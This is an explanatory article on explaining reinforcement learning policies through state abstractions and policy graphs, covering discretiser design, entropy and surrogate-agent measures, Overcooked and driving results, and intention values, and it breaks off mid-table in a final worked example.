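# Choosing state abstractions for explaining sequential decision policies to users

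## Background: policies, abstract states and policy graphs

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and a user can learn almost nothing about why the agent chose a particular action by reading the network's numerical weights.

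One way to explain a policy is to study its behaviour without looking inside the network. A researcher watches the agent act, groups the many situations it meets into a small number of described ones, and records what the agent tends to do in each. The described situations are called abstract states, the grouping is a state abstraction, and the person who receives the explanation is the explainee. The explanation is often a policy graph, whose nodes are abstract states and whose edges give the observed probabilities of actions and of what follows them. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classified more than 250 papers and found 34 that replace an opaque policy with a readable substitute. Nine of those substitutes are graphs of some kind.

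### A robot in a corridor

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s,a) that gives the immediate payoff of action a in state s, and a transition function p that gives the probability of each possible next state. Many authors add a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

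Suppose a kitchen robot works in a corridor of five cells, with a crate of onions in cell 1 and a pot in cell 5. The state has three parts: the robot's cell, whether it holds an onion, and its battery charge in tenths of a percent. The robot has three actions: Left, Right and Use. Left and Right move it one cell, except that one time in five its wheels slip and it stays where it is. Use picks up an onion if the robot is at the crate with an empty hand, drops the onion into the pot if the robot is at the pot holding one, and otherwise does nothing. Every step drains a tenth of a percent of charge. The reward is 1 for each onion that lands in the pot and 0 otherwise.

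A policy can be deterministic, assigning one action to each state, or stochastic, assigning a probability to each action in each state. This robot's policy is deterministic and does not depend on the charge. When the robot holds an onion, it goes Right until it reaches the pot, then takes Use. When its hand is empty, it goes Left until it reaches the crate, then takes Use.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy. One might begin with (cell 1, empty, 100.0%), Use, (cell 1, onion, 99.9%), Right, (cell 2, onion, 99.8%), Right, (cell 2, onion, 99.7%), Right, (cell 3, onion, 99.6%). The second Right left the robot in cell 2 because its wheels slipped. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and training aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

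Even this toy example has 5 × 2 × 1,001 = 10,010 states. A printed list of the whole policy, with lines such as "cell 3, onion, 88.4 percent: Right", would be complete and correct but nearly useless. Readers would still have to work out that the charge makes no difference and that the robot is carrying onions to a pot. The answer to "what does it do when it has an onion?" would be spread over 5,005 lines. A driving agent's policy can't even be printed as a finite list, because its state includes continuous speeds and positions. Explaining either policy therefore requires grouping the states first.

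### From a recording to a policy graph

The work starts with a recording of the agent's actions and states, or as much of them as an observer can see. It does not require access to the network, the reward function or the training data. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, advise keeping the raw states as well as the grouped versions, because the grouping will have to change if the questions or the explainee change later.

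The discretiser is the function that turns a raw state into a discrete description. A hand-made discretiser consists of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the state, such as "the pot is full". Papers in this area often also use "predicate" for a variable with a few named values, as shorthand for a set of statements of which exactly one is true. For the corridor, suppose the designer picks the predicates *hand* ("onion" or "empty") and *place* ("crate", "between" or "pot"). The discretiser then maps cells 2, 3 and 4 to "between" and ignores the charge, which reduces the 10,010 raw states to six abstract ones.

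Actions sometimes need to be converted into discrete labels too. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) builds a policy graph from 830 scenes of recorded city driving in nuScenes, a public dataset. NuScenes has no action labels for the recorded car, so the paper defines thresholds on speed, acceleration and steering angle to assign labels such as Brake, GoStraight or GasTurnRight.

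After that the construction is counting. Let N(s) be the number of times the agent acted from abstract state s, N(s,a) the number of times it took action a there, N(s,a,s') the number of times s' followed, and N the total number of steps. The estimates are

- P(s) = N(s) / N, the share of time the agent spends in s
- P(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s), the policy as seen through the grouping
- P(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a), the response of the world

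Suppose the recording covers twenty of the robot's round trips and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the wheels slip on exactly one move in five at every cell. The recording then has 240 steps, which sort as follows.

| Abstract state | Visits | Action | Next abstract state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty, crate | 20 | Use 20 | onion, crate 20 |
| onion, crate | 25 | Right 25 | onion, between 20; onion, crate 5 |
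| onion, between | 75 | Right 75 | onion, between 55; onion, pot 20 |
| onion, pot | 20 | Use 20 | empty, pot 20 |
| empty, pot | 25 | Left 25 | empty, between 20; empty, pot 5 |
| empty, between | 75 | Left 75 | empty, between 55; empty, crate 20 |

For "onion, between" this gives P(s) = 75/240, or 0.31. P(Right|s) is 75/75 = 1, and the probability that moving Right from there brings the robot to the pot is 20/75, or 0.27. The policy graph has a circle for each row and an arrow for each entry in the last column, with the probabilities written on the arrows. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues store one number per arrow, P(s',a|s), which is the product of the two conditional probabilities.

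### Questions to put to a graph

Interpreting a policy through groups of states predates the use of predicates to define those groups. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run reward of each action, on three Atari games. They took 120,000 game states, recorded the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer for each, and projected them onto a map where states with similar activations lie close together. They coloured the map by hand-made features, such as the player's position or the number of lives left, and inspected each cluster to see what its members had in common. They also built a version in which an algorithm forms the clusters from the network's activations and infers how the agent moves between them, but a person still had to describe what the clusters meant.

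Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, started instead with words, in the form of predicates written by people. Their algorithms used these predicates to describe a robot's policy and to answer questions from the people working beside it. They demonstrated this on controllers written as conditional logic and on controllers that used tabular or deep reinforcement learning. They aimed, among other things, to help non-experts find faults. Later work on policy graphs adopted three of their question types: "When do you do action a?", "Why did you not do action a?" and "What will you do in situation X?"

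All three questions have mechanical answers in the corridor. To answer "when do you take Use?", we collect every abstract state in which Use is the most frequent action. These are "onion, pot" and "empty, crate", so the answer is that the robot takes Use when it is holding an onion at the pot or is empty-handed at the crate. This explains the action well and is much shorter than the list.

Suppose a user asks a robot carrying an onion between the crate and the pot, "Why did you not take Use?" We can answer by finding the nearest abstract state where Use is the usual action and comparing it with the robot's state. That state is "onion, pot", which differs only in *place*, so the answer is that the robot was not yet at the pot.

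The question "What will you do at the pot?" matches two abstract states, with 45 visits between them. Pooling their counts gives Left 56 percent of the time and Use 44 percent. The split arises because the question doesn't specify what the robot is holding, not because the robot is undecided. Leaving that detail out of the grouping would have the same effect.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point to two limits of these answers. First, they concern only the immediate step, so they don't refer to what the agent is working towards. Including that requires an additional method for assigning intentions to the agent. Second, the data may not cover a "why not" question. The robot never went Left with an onion in the recording, so the graph has no estimate of what would have followed if it had. They argue that a proper answer to such questions needs a causal model of the environment, which counts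 of observed behaviour cannot provide.

### Too few groups, too many groups

If the designer had kept only *hand*, there would be two abstract states with 120 visits each. With an onion, the robot took Right 100 times and Use 20 times, so P(Right|onion) is 0.83 and P(Use|onion) is 0.17. The graph therefore represents a deterministic policy as stochastic. Use is not the most frequent action in either state, so an explanation based on each state's most frequent action would imply that the robot never takes Use.

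The loss also shows up in the behaviour of a surrogate agent, which draws its actions from the graph. The surrogate would need six steps on average to carry an onion across the corridor and six more to draw Use at the pot. The real robot needs five steps and then one, so the surrogate would deliver half as many onions. With the six-state graph, the surrogate would match the robot exactly because every node in that graph has a single action.

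Keeping only the robot's cell is worse. In cell 3 the recording has 25 moves Right and 25 moves Left, so a surrogate would wander. Zahavy and colleagues noted the same effect in their clusters, where grouping is one reason a nearly deterministic policy looks more random than it is. In their example from the game Seaquest, the decisive difference is a few pixels that show whether the submarine has picked up a diver. Surfacing with a diver refills the air, but surfacing without one loses a life. A grouping based on the screen's general appearance would put these two situations together.

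The opposite mistake is to keep every detail. If the description includes the charge, no abstract state occurs twice, because the charge falls at every step. The graph becomes a single chain of 240 nodes. All its probabilities equal 1, so the transitions look certain even though each node was visited only once. In the trajectory above, the wheels slipped in cell 2 at 99.8 percent charge and gripped at 99.7 percent, so the graph gives slipping there a probability of 1 at the first charge level and 0 at the second. The other 9,770 possible states have no data.

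Between these extremes, each predicate the designer adds makes the estimated probabilities less precise, whether or not it matters to the agent, because it leaves fewer visits to each abstract state. The standard error of a probability p estimated from n independent observations is √(p(1−p)/n). Estimated from 25 visits, the slip rate of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.08. Adding one more two-valued predicate that splits the visits evenly raises the error to about 0.11 in each half.

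The number of possible abstract states grows quickly in practice. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues worked with Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook onion soup and deliver it. Their simplest discretiser records what the agent holds, the state of the pot, and the best next move towards each of five things in the kitchen. For a kitchen with one pot, this gives 155,520 combinations of values. Adding just what the partner holds and the direction in which it stands multiplies that by 40, to 6,220,800. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of at most 400 steps, which gives at most 600,000 observations. Comparing these totals overstates the shortage of data, since most combinations can't occur in a given kitchen, where the positions of the items are tied to one another.

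The driving data is even sparser. The eleven predicates that Montese and colleagues chose have 122,880 possible combinations, but 830 scenes of forty frames give only about 33,000 observations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the critical situations, which people most want explained, tend to be less frequent.

### When the past starts to matter

Grouping can also break the Markov property, even when the original process has it. In the six-state graph, a Right from "onion, between" leads to the pot with probability 0.27. But a robot that has just left the crate is in cell 2, where its chance of reaching the pot on the next move is zero. In cell 4, the last one before the pot, the chance is 0.8. The 0.27 is an average over the three cells and is wrong for each of them. Someone who knew how the robot had entered the corridor, and how many moves ago, could predict better than the graph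 does, whereas in a Markov process this history would not improve a prediction made from the current state.

The graph gives the correct average time in "onion, between", 3.75 steps, but the wrong spread, because it allows a crossing in one step and the robot needs at least three. One-step answers about the agent's action are unaffected, because the robot goes Right from all three cells. Predictions several steps ahead can be wrong, because they multiply probabilities along a path as though each transition depended only on the current node.

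Some groupings preserve the Markov property. If we keep the exact cell and the hand and drop only the charge, the ten remaining abstract states still form a Markov process, since the charge affects neither the robot nor the wheels. A grouping can lose the property when it merges states that differ in what happens next. Zahavy and colleagues warned that their clustered models are not necessarily Markovian. A designer can fix a particular case by adding a predicate that records the missing history, but this creates more abstract states, with fewer visits to each.

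### States the recording never contained

Users will eventually ask about a situation that does not appear in the recorded data. The usual solution is to define a distance between abstract states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the simplest one, the unweighted number of predicates on which two states differ. If a state has no data, their method uses the probabilities of a recorded state close to it.

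Suppose the designer adds a third predicate to the corridor, *battery low*, which is true below 20 percent. The charge never fell below 76 percent in the recording, so the predicate was never true. If a user asks what the robot does when it has an onion, is between the crate and the pot, and has a low battery, the method finds the same state with a healthy battery, at distance one, and returns Right. That is correct for this robot, but a robot that turns back to a charger below 20 percent would have left the same recording, and the answer would be false for it.

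Borrowing an answer from a nearby state is riskier when small changes to the state change the agent's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures how far the same action extends around a state for deterministic policies. Starting from one state, the algorithm changes one factor at a time by the smallest possible amount and continues while the agent's action stays the same. Elashkin and Grumberg call the resulting set of states a robustness region. They tested the algorithm on Taxi-v3, a small grid game in which a taxi fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. When a fully trained agent was about to pick up the passenger, the region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi one cell, or the passenger to another landmark, changed the action. In a state where the same agent drove south, the region contained 125 states. An answer borrowed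 from a near neighbour would often be right about driving, but it would be wrong about picking up unless the neighbour differed only in the destination.

The region also depends on how far the agent has been trained. Halfway through training, the agent drove the wrong way in that same road state, and the region had shrunk to that state alone.

The distance depends on the designer's description too. Elashkin and Grumberg divide the factors of a state into numerical and categorical ones and add up two kinds of difference:

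d(s,s') = Σ |x − x'| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ

In the corridor, if *place* is a name, the crate and the pot are at distance 1. If the designer uses the cell number instead, they are at distance 4, which matches the floor plan better. Elashkin and Grumberg stress that the distance between two states, and so which states are neighbours, depends on the choice of factors, and that the quality of their explanations is limited by the factors the user picked.

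A better distance doesn't always help, though. Suppose the recording had missed the state where the robot stands at the pot with an onion. With cell numbers, that state's neighbours are cell 4 with an onion, where the robot goes Right, and cell 5 with an empty hand, where it goes Left. We couldn't infer Use from either neighbour. As with the taxi's pick-up, the action changes at the missing state, so we can only learn it by observing that state.

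### Four rules of thumb for a discretiser

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues condense their experience into four properties that a designer should aim for:

- There is a distance between abstract states, so that similar ones can stand in for each other when data is short.
- The set of abstract states is small enough that new observations mostly fall into states already seen.
- The explainee can understand from the description what the original state was like. The understanding may be partial, as long as it is enough to make sense of the behaviour.
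- The descriptions can express the desires that the explainee wants to test. A desire is a hypothesis about what the agent wants, written as a set of abstract states and an action to be done in them.

The distance and the small size make the probabilities more reliable, since each is based on more observations. But describing the agent's situation intelligibly and expressing desires both require a richer vocabulary, which produces more abstract states and leaves fewer observations for each probability. In the corridor, the desire to put an onion in the pot is the state "onion, pot" with the action Use. We can't express this desire with *hand* alone, because the closest version, Use while holding an onion, would also count a robot that took Use pointlessly at the crate.

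Montese and colleagues met the same limit with driving data. They tried several discretisers and chose one that did well on their measures while keeping the set of states manageable, and they insisted that the predicates fit the desires being tested. One desire was to stop at a red light, but the nuScenes maps record where traffic lights are and not their colour. The predicate could therefore only record whether a light faces the car, and they had to treat every light as red. Another predicate records whether there are pedestrians in the drivable area ahead. It cannot distinguish someone stepping in front of the car from a police officer directing traffic. Montese and colleagues suggest giving it more values.

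Even a well-chosen predicate can also be assigned the wrong value. In one scene, the car started a lane change earlier than the graph indicated. The researchers traced the mismatch to a stretch of lane divider that exists on the street but is missing from the map, which caused the discretiser to place the car in the wrong abstract states for the first part of the scene.

These are rules of thumb, and nobody has proved that following them yields a good explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this about their own choices, saying that the plain predicates and the unweighted distance worked well enough for the problems they tackled. They expect difficulty where the input is an image, and they think any manageable grouping of states in games like chess would lose information that an explanation needs. The rules also don't specify how many predicates are enough. The researchers advise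 treating the first discretiser as a draft, measuring the graph it produces, then revising the discretiser and measuring again. Experts will tend to guess the relevant predicates sooner, but anyone willing to do more rounds can use the procedure.

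## How well a grouping predicts the agent's behaviour

A designer who revises a discretiser needs a way to tell whether the new version is better. One criterion is how certain a reader who knows the abstract state can be about what the agent will do next and what will follow. Researchers measure this mainly by computing the uncertainty left in the graph, and by letting a surrogate agent act from the graph and comparing its results with the original agent's.

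### Uncertainty about the next step

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, a fair coin flip has one bit, and a choice among six equally likely actions has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. For an abstract state s, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the state entropy over pairs of next action and next state:

H(s) = −Σ P(s',a|s) log₂ P(s',a|s)

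Because P(s',a|s) is the product of P(a|s) and P(s'|s,a), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, this splits exactly into two parts, H(s) = H_a(s) + H_w(s):

- H_a(s) = −Σ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s), summed over actions
- H_w(s) = −Σ P(a|s) Σ P(s'|s,a) log₂ P(s'|s,a), summed over actions and next states

The action entropy H_a is the uncertainty about what the agent will do. The world entropy H_w is the uncertainty that remains about the next abstract state once the action is known. "World" here means everything outside the agent, including any other agents.

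Suppose the designer of the corridor graph had kept only *place*. The state "pot" would have 45 visits. In 25 of them the robot chose Left, reaching "between" 20 times and slipping 5 times. In the other 20 it chose Use and stayed at the pot. The action split of 25 to 20 gives H_a = 0.99 bits. The result of Use has no uncertainty, and the result of Left has 0.72 bits (the entropy of a one-in-five slip), so H_w = 25/45 × 0.72 = 0.40 bits. The total is 1.39 bits.

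To score a whole graph, we average over its states, weighting each by P(s), the share of time the agent spends there. For the 240-step recording of the robot, this gives:

| Predicates kept | States visited | H_a | H_w | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
| *place* | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| *hand* | 2 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| *hand*, *place* | 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
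| *hand*, exact cell | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *hand*, exact cell, charge | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graph with one state has zero world entropy (H_w), because the next state is always the same. It also explains nothing, since every question about the robot gets the same answer. A low H_w alone therefore does not show that a grouping is good.

The total can also mislead. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a graph with zero entropy as perfect and its explanations as entirely reliable. By that standard, the two-state graph built from *hand* (0.65) scores slightly better than the six-state graph (0.67), even though only the six-state graph shows when the robot takes Use. The useless chain of 240 nodes has the best score, so entropy means little unless the designer also checks how many times each state was visited.

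### What another predicate does to each part

Adding a predicate can't raise the average action entropy, provided both graphs come from the same recording. The predicate splits a state into parts, each with its own action frequencies. The agent's action becomes easier to predict if these frequencies differ between the parts; otherwise the entropy stays the same.

World entropy has no such guarantee. A new predicate adds information about the current state, which can make the next state easier to predict, but it also adds a detail to the next state that the graph has to predict. The second effect is usually larger. Adding *place* to *hand* raised H_w from 0 to 0.67, since the graph now had to predict whether the robot would get to the next place. Replacing *place* with the exact cell is an exception, because whether a move from a known cell succeeds (it does four times in five) is slightly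 easier to predict than whether the robot leaves "between" (a 27 percent chance).

A rise in H_w is therefore not necessarily a fault, because the graph may only be describing something it used to leave out. But it matters to a user who wants to know what will happen several steps ahead, since the uncertainty builds up along the path.

### Letting the graph act

Entropy describes the graph, but it doesn't show whether an agent relying on that graph would behave like the original. The surrogate test does this directly, by comparing what the two agents earn. Over episodes of T steps, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the reward difference as

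ΔR(T) = expected reward of the original − expected reward of the surrogate

Over 240 steps in the corridor, ΔR is about 10 onions for the surrogate built on *hand* alone and zero for the six-state surrogate. Here ΔR identifies the better grouping, which total entropy did not. The test treats lost reward as a sign of lost reliability because predicates relevant to explaining an action should also be relevant to choosing it.

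Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao proposed this kind of test in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021), after finding that they could judge whether an explanation sounded sensible but not whether it had anything to do with the agent. In their simulation, Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their first discretiser had ten predicates, such as "pole falling left", and produced readable explanations. But the surrogate, which took the most frequent action in each state, often dropped the pole or ran off the track. They suspected that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving. They added two predicates for this case, and the surrogate then worked.

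They then trained 105 agents for different lengths of time and built a graph for each. The original agents kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65 percent of runs, and the surrogates did so in 78.16 percent. When a coin flip at each step decided whether the original or the surrogate chose the action, the rate was still 72.95 percent. Mixing the original's actions with random ones instead cut the rate to 5.54 percent, so the similar results weren't just because it is easy to recover from mistakes in Cartpole.

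The surrogate matched the original policy much less closely in individual runs. Although all policies faced the same starting situations, the correlation between the original's and the surrogate's average movement was 0.26 for the cart and 0.55 for the pole. Climent and colleagues concluded that the graph gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy but may not explain its behaviour precisely in a particular run. This is a serious limit for a user who asks about one incident, and it would not show up in a comparison of average rewards.

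The test also needs an environment in which the surrogate can act. The driving scenes that Montese and colleagues used are recordings, so the surrogate's actions can't change what happens next.

### Scoring recorded trajectories

Trajectory likelihood requires only recordings. It is the probability that the graph assigns to a sequence of states and actions the original agent actually produced:

P(trajectory) = Π P(s',a|s), multiplied over its steps

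Researchers usually report the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower is better. On the recording used to build the graph, the average per step in base 2 equals the total entropy H, so the score adds information only on new recordings. The 240-node chain predicts its own recording perfectly, but in a new run the wheels would slip at different charge levels. The chain gives those transitions a probability of zero, which would make the negative logarithm infinite. Researchers replace the zero with a small probability so that one unseen transition doesn't determine the whole score.

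Likelihood has the same bias as total entropy when we compare groupings, because a graph with more predicates has to predict more about each next state. Scoring only the actions, with P(a|s) instead of P(s',a|s), would be fairer because the actions are the same under every grouping.

### Overcooked and the four discretisers

The largest comparison of these measures uses Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooking video game. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for research on collaboration between people and agents. Two agents share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A soup takes three onions in a pot and 20 steps of cooking, after which an agent scoops it into a dish and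 carries it to the service counter. Only the delivery earns a reward, and both agents receive it no matter who delivers (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, *Policy Graphs and Intention*, 2025).

The 2024 comparison by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reports entropy and ΔR for three layouts. Simple is a cramped room with one pot, where the agents easily get in each other's way. In Random 0, a counter divides the kitchen, and the agent on the left has to pass onions and dishes to the agent on the right. Unident_s is also divided, but each side has everything needed to make soup.

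They built graphs for three kinds of agent. PPO Agent 1 learned alongside a similar partner through proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The human-collaborating agent learned through the same algorithm, but with a partner that imitates recorded human play. The random agent ignores the state altogether. For each one they observed 1,500 episodes and applied four discretisers:

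- D1 records what the agent holds, the state of each pot (empty, waiting, cooking or finished), and the best next action for reaching the onions, tomatoes, dishes, pots and service counter.
- D2 is D1 plus what the partner holds.
- D3 is D1 plus the compass direction in which the partner stands.
- D4 is D1 plus both facts about the partner.

The published table of results seems to reverse the sign of ΔR, which by the formula should be positive when the surrogate does worse. In Random 0, the human-collaborating agent and its partner earned 107.99 on average, and the table lists ΔR as −107.99 for both D1 and D2. Under the formula, both surrogates would have had to earn exactly twice the original reward. If the table instead gives the surrogate's reward minus the original's, both earned nothing, which is far more plausible and fits the researchers' comment that richer descriptions are generally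 more faithful. The figures below for the human-collaborating agent keep the printed sign, and the last column is based on this second reading.

| Layout | Discretiser | H_a | H_w | H | ΔR as printed | Surrogate's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple (original earns 251.26) | D1 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 1.98 | −60.96 | 190.30 |
| | D2 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 2.15 | −34.66 | 216.60 |
| | D3 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 2.10 | −25.26 | 226.00 |
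| | D4 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 2.21 | −7.36 | 243.90 |
| Random 0 (original earns 107.99) | D1 | 1.70 | 0.48 | 2.17 | −107.99 | 0 |
| | D2 | 1.57 | 0.68 | 2.25 | −107.99 | 0 |
| | D3 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 2.44 | 0.61 | 108.60 |
| | D4 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 8.61 | 116.60 |

In Simple, as expected, action entropy falls from 1.46 to 1.31 bits between D1 and D4, while world entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.90 because the graph must also predict the partner's movements. The surrogate's loss shrinks from 24 percent of the original reward to 3 percent. Since this large improvement comes with a drop of only 0.15 bits in action entropy, the actions that become more predictable evidently matter a great deal for making the soup. Choosing the grouping with the lowest total entropy would have selected D1, which has the worst surrogate.

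PPO Agent 1 shows the same pattern in Simple, with action entropy falling from 1.68 to 1.43 and the loss from 5 percent to 1 percent. Its losses in all three layouts are whole percentages of the original reward, which suggests that someone rounded them before converting them back into points. The rounding may have hidden smaller differences between its surrogates.

The extra predicates help little in Unident_s. The human-collaborating agent's action entropy falls from 1.86 to 1.74, but world entropy rises from 0.27 to 0.76, and the surrogate loses 11 to 13 percent whichever discretiser it uses. The researchers say that this agent failed to train properly in that layout and that its partner did all the work. In that case, the team's shared reward is a poor guide to whether the graph has captured this agent's behaviour.

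In an earlier Overcooked test by the same research group, with nearly the same four sets of predicates, the smallest set gave the best trajectory likelihood in all five layouts. In the Simple layout, the negative log-likelihood of PPO Agent 1's episodes averaged 880 with the smallest set and 1,042 with the largest. That is about 2.2 and 2.6 per step. If the logarithms are to base 2, these values are close to the total entropies of 2.13 and 2.45 bits in the 2024 comparison.

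### When lower entropy picks the wrong predicate

Action entropy and the surrogate test give the most different results on Random 0. The surrogate that includes where the partner stands (D3) matches the original, while the one that includes what the partner holds (D2) scores zero. The D3 surrogate's difference of 0.61 from the original is well within chance, because the original's average over 500 episodes has a standard error of about 2. A designer who used action entropy to choose one extra predicate would choose D2, because it reduces the human-collaborating agent's action entropy to 1.57, compared with 1.65 for D3.

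One likely reason is that the average weights each state by the time the agent spends in it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that in Random 0 this agent spends 80 percent of its time waiting for onions, because its partner often blocks it. Its fidgeting while it waits makes up most of the average but doesn't affect the soup. A predicate that helps to predict the fidgeting can therefore lower H_a more than one that determines a few decisive moves. The 2024 paper makes the same point with a toy traffic light, where the grouping with the lower action entropy is the one that can't represent the best policy. An unweighted average over states would give rare states more influence, whether or not they matter.

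Another possible reason is that entropy only covers situations the original agent reached. One wrong action can take a surrogate into a situation the original never reached, where the graph has no data. This happened in the earlier Overcooked test to a surrogate that always took the most frequent action. In Random 0, it spent 31 percent of its steps in abstract states missing from its graph with D2's facts about the partner, and at most 0.3 percent with each of the other three sets.

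In that earlier test, predicates about the partner were unnecessary in most layouts but crucial where the layout forced the agents to cooperate. In Random 0, the surrogates needed the partner's position to do well. The 2024 results support this for the human-collaborating agent but not for PPO Agent 1, whose surrogates lost only 3 to 5 percent in Random 0 with any of the four discretisers. Which predicates are needed therefore depends on how the particular agent has learned to cooperate as well as on the layout.

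Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and Vázquez-Salceda, who present the software library that builds these graphs, write that the surrogates closely mimic the original agents. The failures of D1 and D2 in Random 0 show that how closely they do so depends heavily on the discretiser.

### The random agent as a baseline

The random agent chooses uniformly among the six actions, so no predicate helps predict its actions, and its true action entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits in every state. The measured values run from 2.54 to 2.58 across the three layouts and four discretisers. The paper gives each action's probability as 20 percent, but six equally likely actions have a probability of about 17 percent each, and the measured entropies fit six actions.

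In Simple, the random agent's action entropy drops from 2.57 bits with D1 to 2.54 with D4, although the added predicates can't help predict its choices. The drop occurs because D4 spreads the same observations over more states, and the agent's choices look less random than they are in states with few visits. The human-collaborating agent's entropy drops by 0.15 bits in the same layout, five times as much, so most of that drop is probably real. The comparison is rough because the two agents visit different states. Still, a designer who sees a drop of only 0.02 or 0.03 bits should suspect the same artefact.

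The baseline also shows a weakness in ΔR. The random agent and its partner earn 21.55 in Simple, and all four surrogates come within one point of that, because imitating a random agent only requires acting at random. A ΔR near zero can therefore show that the graph has kept what matters for the reward, but not that the agent's behaviour is predictable or has any purpose to explain. Action entropy does distinguish the random agent from a trained one. In Simple with D4, it is 1.43 bits for PPO Agent 1 and 2.54 bits for the random agent.

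### Surrogates that do better than the original

With D4 in Random 0, the human-collaborating agent's surrogate earned 8.61 more than the original agent. If the surrogate's scores vary about as much as the original's, the difference is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. Surrogates also did better than the original agents in Cartpole, where the surrogates of agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs and the agents themselves succeeded in fewer.

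A surrogate that cooks better than the original agent is welcome if the user wants a good cook, but it must be doing something the original doesn't do. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that such a result casts doubt on whether the graph reliably explains the original agent.

A surrogate that always takes the most frequent action is more likely to outperform the original agent, because it removes the agent's occasional odd moves. In the earlier Overcooked test, such surrogates beat the originals in Simple and Unident_s but performed poorly in Random 1, a layout with narrow corridors, where surrogates that sampled their actions scored nearly as well as the originals. The group therefore recommended sampling for explanations. If an agent hesitates at the pot one time in ten, a surrogate that never hesitates will deliver more soup, but an explanation based on it will leave out the fault that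 a user may be trying to find.

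## How intentions are computed from a policy graph

Even a grouping that predicts every action may not give users a satisfying answer when they ask why the agent acted. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the example of a cook who puts a pot on the hob. Comparing abstract states gives an answer like "because the pot was full of water and the hob was free", but most cooks would say that they were making pasta.

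### Explaining an action by its purpose

In the psychologist Bertram Malle's account, people explain unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze, by its causes. They explain deliberate actions mostly by the person's reasons, meaning what the person was trying to achieve and how the action would help. According to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, about three in four explanations of deliberate actions give such reasons. The rest describe the background that gave the person those reasons, or the circumstances that allowed the action to succeed.

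Giving reasons also keeps explanations short. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), by Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that answers "Why did you move up?" with "Because I wanted a sponge". The agent explains where it saw the sponge only if the user keeps asking.

A trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to an intention. The same paper accepts that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own, but defends using these terms because they help people understand and predict what the systems do. Someone who has watched only a few episodes may see purposes that aren't there, so the policy graph method treats each purpose as a hypothesis and uses the recorded behaviour to calculate how likely the agent is to carry it out.

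### Desires and intention values

The hypothesis is the agent's desire, d = ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of abstract states called the state region and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire there. For Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defined three desires: to serve soup, to put an onion in an empty pot, and to add an onion to a pot that already has one. Only serving earns a reward, so the two onion desires test for steps the agents had to discover themselves.

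Montese and colleagues let any of a set of actions fulfil a desire, instead of a single action, so a car that wants to let a pedestrian cross can either brake or stop. They also wrote "unsafe" desires, which describe conduct they hoped not to find. One is to do anything but brake when there are pedestrians ahead and the car is moving at medium or high speed. At low speed, only accelerating fulfils this unsafe desire, because steering or going straight may be a reasonable way to avoid the pedestrians.

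This form suits goals that end with an action. It doesn't cover goals of keeping a condition true, such as holding Cartpole's pole upright. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave those goals to future work.

The graph directly gives the share of time the agent spends in S_d and the probability that it takes a_d there. But agents usually spend little time in S_d, so these two numbers leave most of their behaviour unexplained. The intention value I_d(s) extends the calculation to every state. It is the probability that the agent, starting from s, will at some point reach S_d and take a_d there:

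I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers all paths from s to S_d on which the agent has not already fulfilled the desire. P(path) is the product of the probabilities P(s',a|s) along the path.

The definition follows an older idea in AI research, that an agent intends something if it can achieve it and has committed to doing so. In the graph, the probability that an action leads to a given next state, P(s'|s,a), represents what the agent can achieve, and the probability that the agent chooses that action, P(a|s), represents its commitment.

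### A worked example

Suppose a robot is trying to return to its charging dock, and we have recorded 58 trips that all start far from the dock. A trip ends when the robot docks, or when someone collects it after it has been stuck for ten steps.

| Abstract state | Steps | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
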